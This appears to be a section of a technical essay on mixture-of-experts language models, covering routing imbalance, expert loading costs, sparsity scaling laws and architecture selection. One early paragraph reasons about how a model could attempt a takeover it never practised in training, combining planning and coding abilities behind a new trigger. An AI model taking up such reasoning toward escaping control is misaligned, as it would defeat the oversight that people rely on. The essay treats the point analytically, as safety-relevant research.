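A network has to store a routine in its parameters even if it rarely runs it. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that, for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters. Going from a thousand features to a million raises this minimum about 2,000-fold.

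Rarely used routines also get fewer training examples. In 10 trillion tokens of text, a routine used on one token in a million gets 10 million examples, which may be plenty, while a routine used on one token in a billion gets 10,000. Between two uses of the one-in-a-million routine, its expert in K2 would process more than 20,000 other tokens, and each could change weights that the routine also uses.

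If a takeover attempt never occurs in training, gradient descent can't build a special routine for it. The model would have to combine abilities it uses for other purposes, such as planning and writing code. This would need little extra storage, since only the trigger would be new, but the model would be attempting something it had never practised.

### How uneven routing is in practice

Real routing is far from uniform. *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026) measured this in DeepSeek-R1, and *TopoEP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured it in all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Patterns behind Chaos* (Yu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) recorded more than 24,000 requests to four large models, including K2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

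| Model | Text | Measured use | With equal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one layer | chatbot prompts | busiest 30% of experts get about 70% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1, generating text | six datasets | busiest 30% of experts get 52–57% | 30% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average layer | mathematics | busiest expert gets 7.3 times the mean | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average layer | computer code | busiest expert gets 7.1 times the mean | 1 |
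| Llama 4 Maverick, layer 7 | mixed requests | some experts get over 16 times the mean | 1 |

If Qwen3-30B-A3B used its experts equally, each would process 6.25 per cent of the tokens in its layer. On mathematical text, the busiest expert in an average layer processes about 46 per cent. In the most uneven layer, the busiest expert processes about 81 per cent, which is 12.9 times the equal share.

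Part of the imbalance comes from testing one kind of text at a time. Yu and colleagues gave Llama 4 the same exam questions in English and Chinese, and only two of the most used experts were the same in both languages. An expert that is rarely used in one language may be used often in the other, so its use over the whole training set could be much closer to average.

Models also differ in how evenly they spread load. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*, spread the experts of five models over 16 chips and compared the chips' loads on English Wikipedia. The Gini coefficient of the loads was 0.105 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and 0.245 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although both run 6 of 64 routed experts and use the same balancing method. Grouping experts by chip hides some of the imbalance between individual experts. Testing with random tokens, as engineers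 often do, overstated the coefficient by a factor of up to 2.35.

*Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) treats mild imbalance as natural in a well-trained model, and reports an expert that took up to 20 per cent of the load. But none of these studies found an expert reserved for something extremely rare. A K2 expert that ran on one token in a million would be used about 20,000 times less often than average.

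Some experts are hardly used on a particular kind of text. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* found many such experts when DeepSeek-V2-Lite worked on mathematics problems. Yet even when the researchers removed only the least-used 25 per cent of experts, performance on mathematics tests fell by more than 10 per cent. An expert's small share of the computation is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

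### Idle weights still take up memory

Training a parameter takes much more memory than storing it. In the common set-up that Zhu and colleagues describe, each parameter needs 16 bytes: two for its value, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for running averages that set the size of each training step. An expert the size of K2's would need about 0.7 gigabytes, however often the router picked it.

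Running a model takes less memory than training it, but every expert still has to be stored where the computer can load it. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on a machine that couldn't hold all the experts in fast memory. At about four bits per parameter, the model takes up 134 gigabytes, of which each token uses about 12. The machine had to read experts from disk as they were needed, and it generated only 0.44 tokens per second. Reaching 10 tokens per second would require reading 120 gigabytes per second.

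Large providers keep all the experts in fast memory, but chips still have to load an expert's weights from there before they can use them. To share this work, providers process many users' requests together. As with the neurons of a sparse dense layer, the chips must then load every expert that at least one token needs. If routing is uniform and independent, each token misses a given expert with probability 1 − k/N, so the expected number loaded for B tokens is

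N(1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ)

For a layer of K2, this gives:

| Tokens in the batch | Experts loaded | Experts loaded per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 60 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 284 | 4.4 |
| 256 | 382 | 1.5 |

With 64 tokens, each token still runs only eight experts, but the chips load about 74 per cent of the layer's experts because different tokens use different experts.

How well the formula fits depends on the model and the requests. Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026) found in *XShare* that it came close for DeepSeek-R1, where it predicts that 8 tokens will use 57 of the 256 experts and 32 tokens will use 163. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 49 of 128 experts in use in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the formula predicts 82 for 16 tokens. Their batches were sometimes smaller than 16, and similar requests tend to use the same experts. K2's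 routing isn't independent either. Yu and colleagues found that, once a token has used a given expert, the most likely fifth of experts account for 53 per cent of the next token's choices.

Loading can take longer than the arithmetic. Oncescu and colleagues model the time for a layer as

time = b × (experts loaded) + a × (expert runs)

where b is the time to load an expert and a is the time to run it on one token. At moderate batch sizes the first term dominates, and in their measurements the average time rose almost exactly in a straight line with the number of experts loaded. An expert that only one token needs takes as long to load as one that all 16 need.

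This makes rarely chosen experts a natural target for savings. Oncescu and colleagues let each token keep its top three experts and choose the rest from those already loaded for other tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this halved the number of experts loaded and cut the layer's running time by 39 per cent, with little change in test scores. Dropping the experts selected by the fewest tokens is riskier. Vankov and colleagues point out that such an expert may be the top choice of the one token that selects it, so removing it can severely reduce accuracy.

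A rarely used routine usually adds no loading time if its expert also does other work. In K2, about three-quarters of 64-token batches would load that expert even if no token needed the routine. Training doesn't discourage the extra loading in the remaining batches, because the prediction loss doesn't include loading time.

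## Choosing the architecture as selection for cheap computation

Before training starts, developers decide how many layers and experts a model has and how many experts each token uses. They pay for the computation, so they base these decisions partly on cost. A preference for cheap computation can therefore shape a model even if its training loss doesn't penalise computation.

### The outer loop

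A developer can't afford to train a hundred full-size models and keep the best one. The usual procedure is cheaper:

1. Train many small models of different shapes and sizes.
2. Fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the loss from a model's shape and the amount of training text.
3. Find the shape with the lowest predicted loss for the available money.
4. Train one large model of that shape.

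Developers choose between architectures in an outer loop around gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters within one architecture. The amount of computation matters at the third step, because computation used for a larger model is not available for training on more text.

Even experiments on small models take a lot of compute. The experiments for *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* used about 20 trillion tokens and 200,000 GPU-hours on models with at most 324 million active parameters. Moonshot trained K2 on fewer tokens, 15.5 trillion. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) lists many model shapes for a single small budget of 10^18 FLOPs, some with 7 layers and others with 12.

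### How sparsity entered the formulas

The standard scaling law for a dense model is

L = e + a/W^α + b/D^β

where W is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token, two to run the network and four to calculate the gradients. With A active parameters, the training compute is therefore

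C = 6AD

A and W are equal in a dense model but can differ in a mixture-of-experts model, where Clark and colleagues (2022) showed that they affect the loss separately. Their experts were each as large as an ordinary feed-forward block. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) also varied the size of the experts. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding that, at equal training compute, the best sparse model has a lower predicted loss than a dense one, and that its advantage grows with the budget. Smaller experts helped too, but Wong and colleagues note that the router's computation made very small and numerous experts impractical.

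*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar et al., 2025) added sparsity to the scaling-law formula and found that the best level depends on what the developer holds fixed. If the total number of parameters is fixed, a sparser model has fewer active ones, and the best level of sparsity falls as the training budget grows. If the total can grow, sparser models do better at every budget. In the same year, Ludziejewski and colleagues found that adding experts lowers the loss without adding FLOPs per token but takes up more memory on the chips, so in practice the best number of experts depends on how much memory the developer has.

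Moonshot fitted its own scaling law before it built K2. It kept the number of active experts at eight and varied the total, so the ratio of total to active experts ranged from 8 to 64. The table gives the training compute needed to reach a validation loss of 1.5 at different ratios, relative to the compute needed at a ratio of 48.

| Total experts per active expert | Routing sparsity | Training compute needed |
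|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.5% | 1.69 |
| 16 | 93.8% | 1.39 |
| 32 | 96.9% | 1.15 |
| 48 | 97.9% | 1.00 |

Each doubling of the ratio reduced compute by a little under a fifth, with no sign that the savings were running out. Moonshot still stopped at a ratio of 48 because sparser models need more complex infrastructure.

Theory doesn't yet explain these gains. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) proves an upper bound on a model's error of roughly

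A^(−2β/d) + A/n + R/n

where n is the number of training examples, β and d describe how smooth and how complex the task is, and R grows slowly with the number of experts. Idle parameters don't lower this bound, and adding experts raises it slightly. The bound limits how large the error can be, so it doesn't contradict experiments in which extra experts help, but it gives no reason why they should.

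### Two designs at equal training compute

The most detailed of the recent laws comes from Amazon. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained sparse models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They measured sparsity by the share of all parameters that are idle on a token, S = 1 − A/W. This is lower than the routing sparsity, because attention and shared experts always run. They started from the form of Abnar and colleagues' law and added G, the number of experts that would together be as wide as one ordinary feed-forward block. The fitted formula is

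L = 0.3129 + 8.462/W^0.1048 + 88.32/D^0.2070 + 0.1828/(1 − S)^0.1249 + 0.7123/((1 − S)^0.5567 × W^0.1702 × G^0.9513)

The second term falls as the model stores more parameters, and the third falls with more training text. The last two terms rise as more of the parameters are inactive, though finer-grained experts reduce the last term.

Suppose two models each use one billion parameters per token and train on 100 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. One has two billion parameters, half of them idle, and the other has 20 billion, 95 per cent of them idle. The first model stands in for a dense one, since the law comes only from sparse models. With G = 4, the terms are, after rounding:

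| Term | 2 billion parameters, 50% idle | 20 billion parameters, 95% idle |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Stored parameters | 0.897 | 0.705 |
| Training text | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Idle share | 0.199 | 0.266 |
| Idle share, size and granularity | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Predicted loss | 1.883 | 1.768 |

The sparser model's extra storage lowers the loss by 0.19, but its higher idle share raises it by about 0.08. The first model would have to train on about 394 billion tokens, using nearly four times the compute, to match the sparser model's loss.

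A developer could also choose a different model size for the same 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. For the half-idle design, the formula gives the lowest loss at about 0.96 billion active parameters, close to the size above. For the sparser design, the best number is only about 0.48 billion, with 208 billion training tokens and a predicted loss of 1.761. The best sparse model does half as much computation per token as the best half-idle one, so the developer can train it on more text with the same FLOPs. Sarkar and colleagues found the same pattern at every compute budget they tried, with the best number of active parameters falling as models became sparser.

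### When idle parameters take up time

In these calculations, idle parameters add no compute, so within the range Sarkar and colleagues tested, the formula always gives the lowest loss at the highest sparsity. But developers buy or rent chips for a period of time, and idle parameters slow the chips down because the training program must store and update every expert and send tokens between chips.

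Sarkar and colleagues calculated the best sparsity for a model trained on 32 NVIDIA chips for five days. When they counted only FLOPs, the best model had 98.5 per cent of its parameters idle. The chips couldn't finish training that model, or any other with more than 96 per cent idle, in five days. When the researchers accounted for each design's real speed, the best sparsity lay between those of the least and most sparse designs, and the predicted loss was 0.031 lower than for the sparsest design on the same chips. In a separate calculation for 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one.

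How much time idle parameters take up depends partly on software. Tao and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, compare designs by the GPU-hours H needed to reach the same loss:

H(sparse) / H(dense) = [F(sparse) / F(dense)] × [R(dense) / R(sparse)]

F is the number of FLOPs needed, and R is the number of useful FLOPs a chip completes per hour. In one illustration, a sparse model needs half as many FLOPs as a dense one, but finishes only 1.08 times as fast with inefficient software and 1.67 times as fast with better software. An older training program from the same group slowed down as the number of experts grew, although the work per token hardly changed, while the new one kept most of its speed. Better software therefore makes the outer loop more likely to select sparser models.

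The router's computation also limits the number of experts. If a layer has a fixed number of FLOPs per token and a fixed k, adding experts means making each one smaller, because each extra expert adds to the router's computation. Wong and colleagues show that the layer stores the most parameters when the router and the experts each use half of the computation. K2's router uses less than 1 per cent, so its designers stopped adding experts far short of this point.

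### The cost of use

A developer trains a model once but may run it on trillions of tokens. An inference-aware scaling law adds the computation for this use to the budget. If users will process U tokens, the total over the model's lifetime is

6AD + 2AU = 2A(3D + U)

When U is small, a developer can reduce total computation by lowering either the number of active parameters, A, or the amount of training text, D. When U is much larger than 3D, D hardly affects the total, so only lowering A reduces it much. The developer can make up for the smaller model by training it on more text.

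Sarkar and colleagues' formula can show the size of this effect, although they left the computation needed to use a trained model for later work. It predicts the same loss, 1.761, for two models with 95 per cent of their parameters idle. One has 0.5 billion active parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens. The other has 0.25 billion active parameters and needs 432 billion tokens. The table gives their total computation in units of 10^20 FLOPs.

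| Tokens processed in use | 0.5 billion active | 0.25 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 100 billion | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 trillion | 16.0 | 11.5 |
| 10 trillion | 106.0 | 56.5 |

The smaller model takes slightly more computation to train, but its total computation, including use, matches the larger model's after about 96 billion tokens and is little more than half as much after 10 trillion. A company that expects heavy demand should therefore choose fewer active parameters than one that only wants the lowest loss for its training budget.

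FLOPs again measure only part of the resources used. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), running a large batch means reading almost all of the model's parameters from memory. Heavy demand therefore also favours a small total parameter count, though less strongly, because many tokens share each read.

Moonshot made at least one such decision for K2. DeepSeek-V3, whose design K2 follows, has 128 attention heads per layer. In Moonshot's tests, doubling the number of heads lowered the validation loss by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. But using 128 heads instead of 64 would have raised the FLOPs needed to run K2 on texts of 128,000 tokens by 83 per cent, so Moonshot kept 64. It accepted slightly worse predictions in exchange for much less computation, the same trade-off that a compute penalty in the loss would encourage.

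### Open models from Mixtral to Kimi K3

Tao and colleagues collected the configurations of 20 open models from the developers' reports. The table shows 13 of them, plus K2 from Moonshot's report. A plus sign marks shared experts. Developers don't all count parameters the same way.

| Model | Year | Routed experts (N) | Used per token (k) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
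| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 8 | 2 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 27.7% |
| DBRX | 2024 | 16 | 4 | 132 billion | 36 billion | 27.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 2024 | 128 | 2 | 480 billion | 17 billion | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 + 1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 128 | 1 + 1 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
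| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 128 | 4 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 + 1 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 512 | 10 + 1 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 512 | 22 + 1 | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2026 | 128 | 4 + 1 | about 428 billion | about 23 billion | 5.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 256 | 8 + 1 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
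| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 384 | 6 + 1 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 + 2 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The active share has fallen a long way since Mixtral, mostly by the end of 2024, but computation per token has not fallen. Kimi K3 has 60 times as many parameters as Mixtral and uses eight times as many on each token. Developers have mostly used sparsity to build larger models, and only sometimes to reduce computation per token. In Qwen's large model, for example, the total rose from 235 to 397 billion parameters while the active number fell from 22 to 17 billion.

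Moonshot, by contrast, made K3 activate a larger share of its parameters than K2. K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as K2 but 3.2 times as many active ones. It also has 93 layers, up from 61 in K2, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Model sizes are still growing elsewhere too. In October 2026 Mistral, which made Mixtral, released the weights of a model with one trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

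### Selection between architectures

The outer loop, in which developers choose an architecture, meets two of the three conditions for a speed prior. The candidate architectures differ in runtime, and developers favour the faster one when two reach the same loss. But the learned parameters don't control the difference in runtime, because developers fix the architecture before training.

The selection therefore can't distinguish between algorithms within the same architecture. If a search and a stored table reach the same loss, developers pay the same amount whichever one gradient descent finds. The scaling law wouldn't reveal the difference either, because it predicts the loss without describing how the network reaches it.

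Developers could select for memorisation without knowing it when they choose an architecture. If sparse architectures lead networks to store more answers, and stored answers lower the loss for less money than general methods do, developers who want the lowest loss for their money will end up with networks that store more. This could happen even if gradient descent favoured neither stored answers nor general methods within any one architecture.

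However, the outer loop is weak selection because it compares few candidates. Moonshot based its sparsity law on five ratios. Even picking the best of 1,000 designs supplies only about 10 bits of information, while gradient descent sets billions of parameters. The candidates are also small, so any method of reasoning that appears only in models with tens of billions of active parameters can't affect a choice that developers base on models with one billion.

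Selection can add up over several generations, because developers start from one another's successful designs. K2 has the same number of layers and active experts as DeepSeek-V3, but half as many attention heads and 50 per cent more experts in total. But each generation changes only a few such numbers, and none of them specifies an algorithm.

### What a smaller budget per token rules out

Architecture probably matters more through the limits it sets on computation. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a network can take on one token, and the width of its vectors limits what it can compare at once.

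Some developers derive these limits directly from the number of active parameters. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model with 119 billion parameters, of which 4 to 4.5 billion are designed to be active. A layer whose vectors have d numbers has about 12d² active parameters, or 201 million when d is 4,096. Dividing 4.5 billion by 201 million gives about 22 layers, and the designers chose 20. Dividing the total of 119 billion instead would give about 590. The designers' nine-billion-parameter version also has 20 layers, so the larger model stores more than twelve times as many parameters without adding sequential steps.

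Choosing an architecture by its loss can hide the harm done by reducing active computation. In the worked example above, the formula predicts a lower loss for the sparse design with 0.48 billion active parameters than with one billion, but the difference is only 0.007. Nakamura and colleagues found that models with more active computation were better at mathematics even at the same training loss. A developer who followed the formula might therefore give up reasoning ability for an improvement in loss too small to notice.

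The example also shows why the loss in ability isn't certain. The smaller model trains on about 22 tokens per stored parameter, and the larger one on five. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the extra text might help reasoning more than the missing computation harms it. We can't tell from the scaling law which effect is larger, because it predicts only the average loss over all tokens. Few of those tokens depend on a long calculation, so a model could get worse at such calculations while its average loss improves.

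Developers could compare candidate architectures on reasoning tests as well as on loss. That would make the outer loop more sensitive to lost reasoning ability, but small models may solve too few hard problems for the comparison to be reliable.

### Longer answers from cheaper tokens

The opposing view is that less computation per token can lead to more computation per problem. If a new design halves the active parameters and the model writes three times as much, total computation rises by 50 per cent, leaving aside attention to earlier text. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which a lower price may lead people to use so much more of something that they spend more on it overall. On this view, sparsity makes long reasoning more practical rather than pushing models towards quick answers.

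Moonshot's models fit this view, though they don't prove it. The company reported K2's original results without extended thinking. Its announcement of *Kimi K3* says the model would launch with maximum thinking effort by default, with lower settings to follow. K3 also uses 3.2 times as many parameters per token as K2, so writing ten times as many tokens on the same problem would take 32 times as much computation. Cheaper tokens could explain the change, but training for long reasoning and growing demand for difficult work could explain it equally well.

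Longer answers in turn affect the choice of architecture, because they increase the number of tokens a developer expects to process. Under the lifetime formula, more tokens make fewer active parameters a better choice. In the table of lifetime costs, the two models tie at 100 billion tokens of use, and the smaller one saves 28 per cent at 1 trillion. A developer who expects long reasoning therefore has a reason to use less computation per token, but the model may then need more tokens to reach an answer. Computation would then move from the single pass through the network into the written text.

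Longer answers help only to the extent that a problem divides into steps that each fit within one token's compute budget. K3's larger active budget and additional layers suggest that its developers did not expect longer answers alone to be enough.
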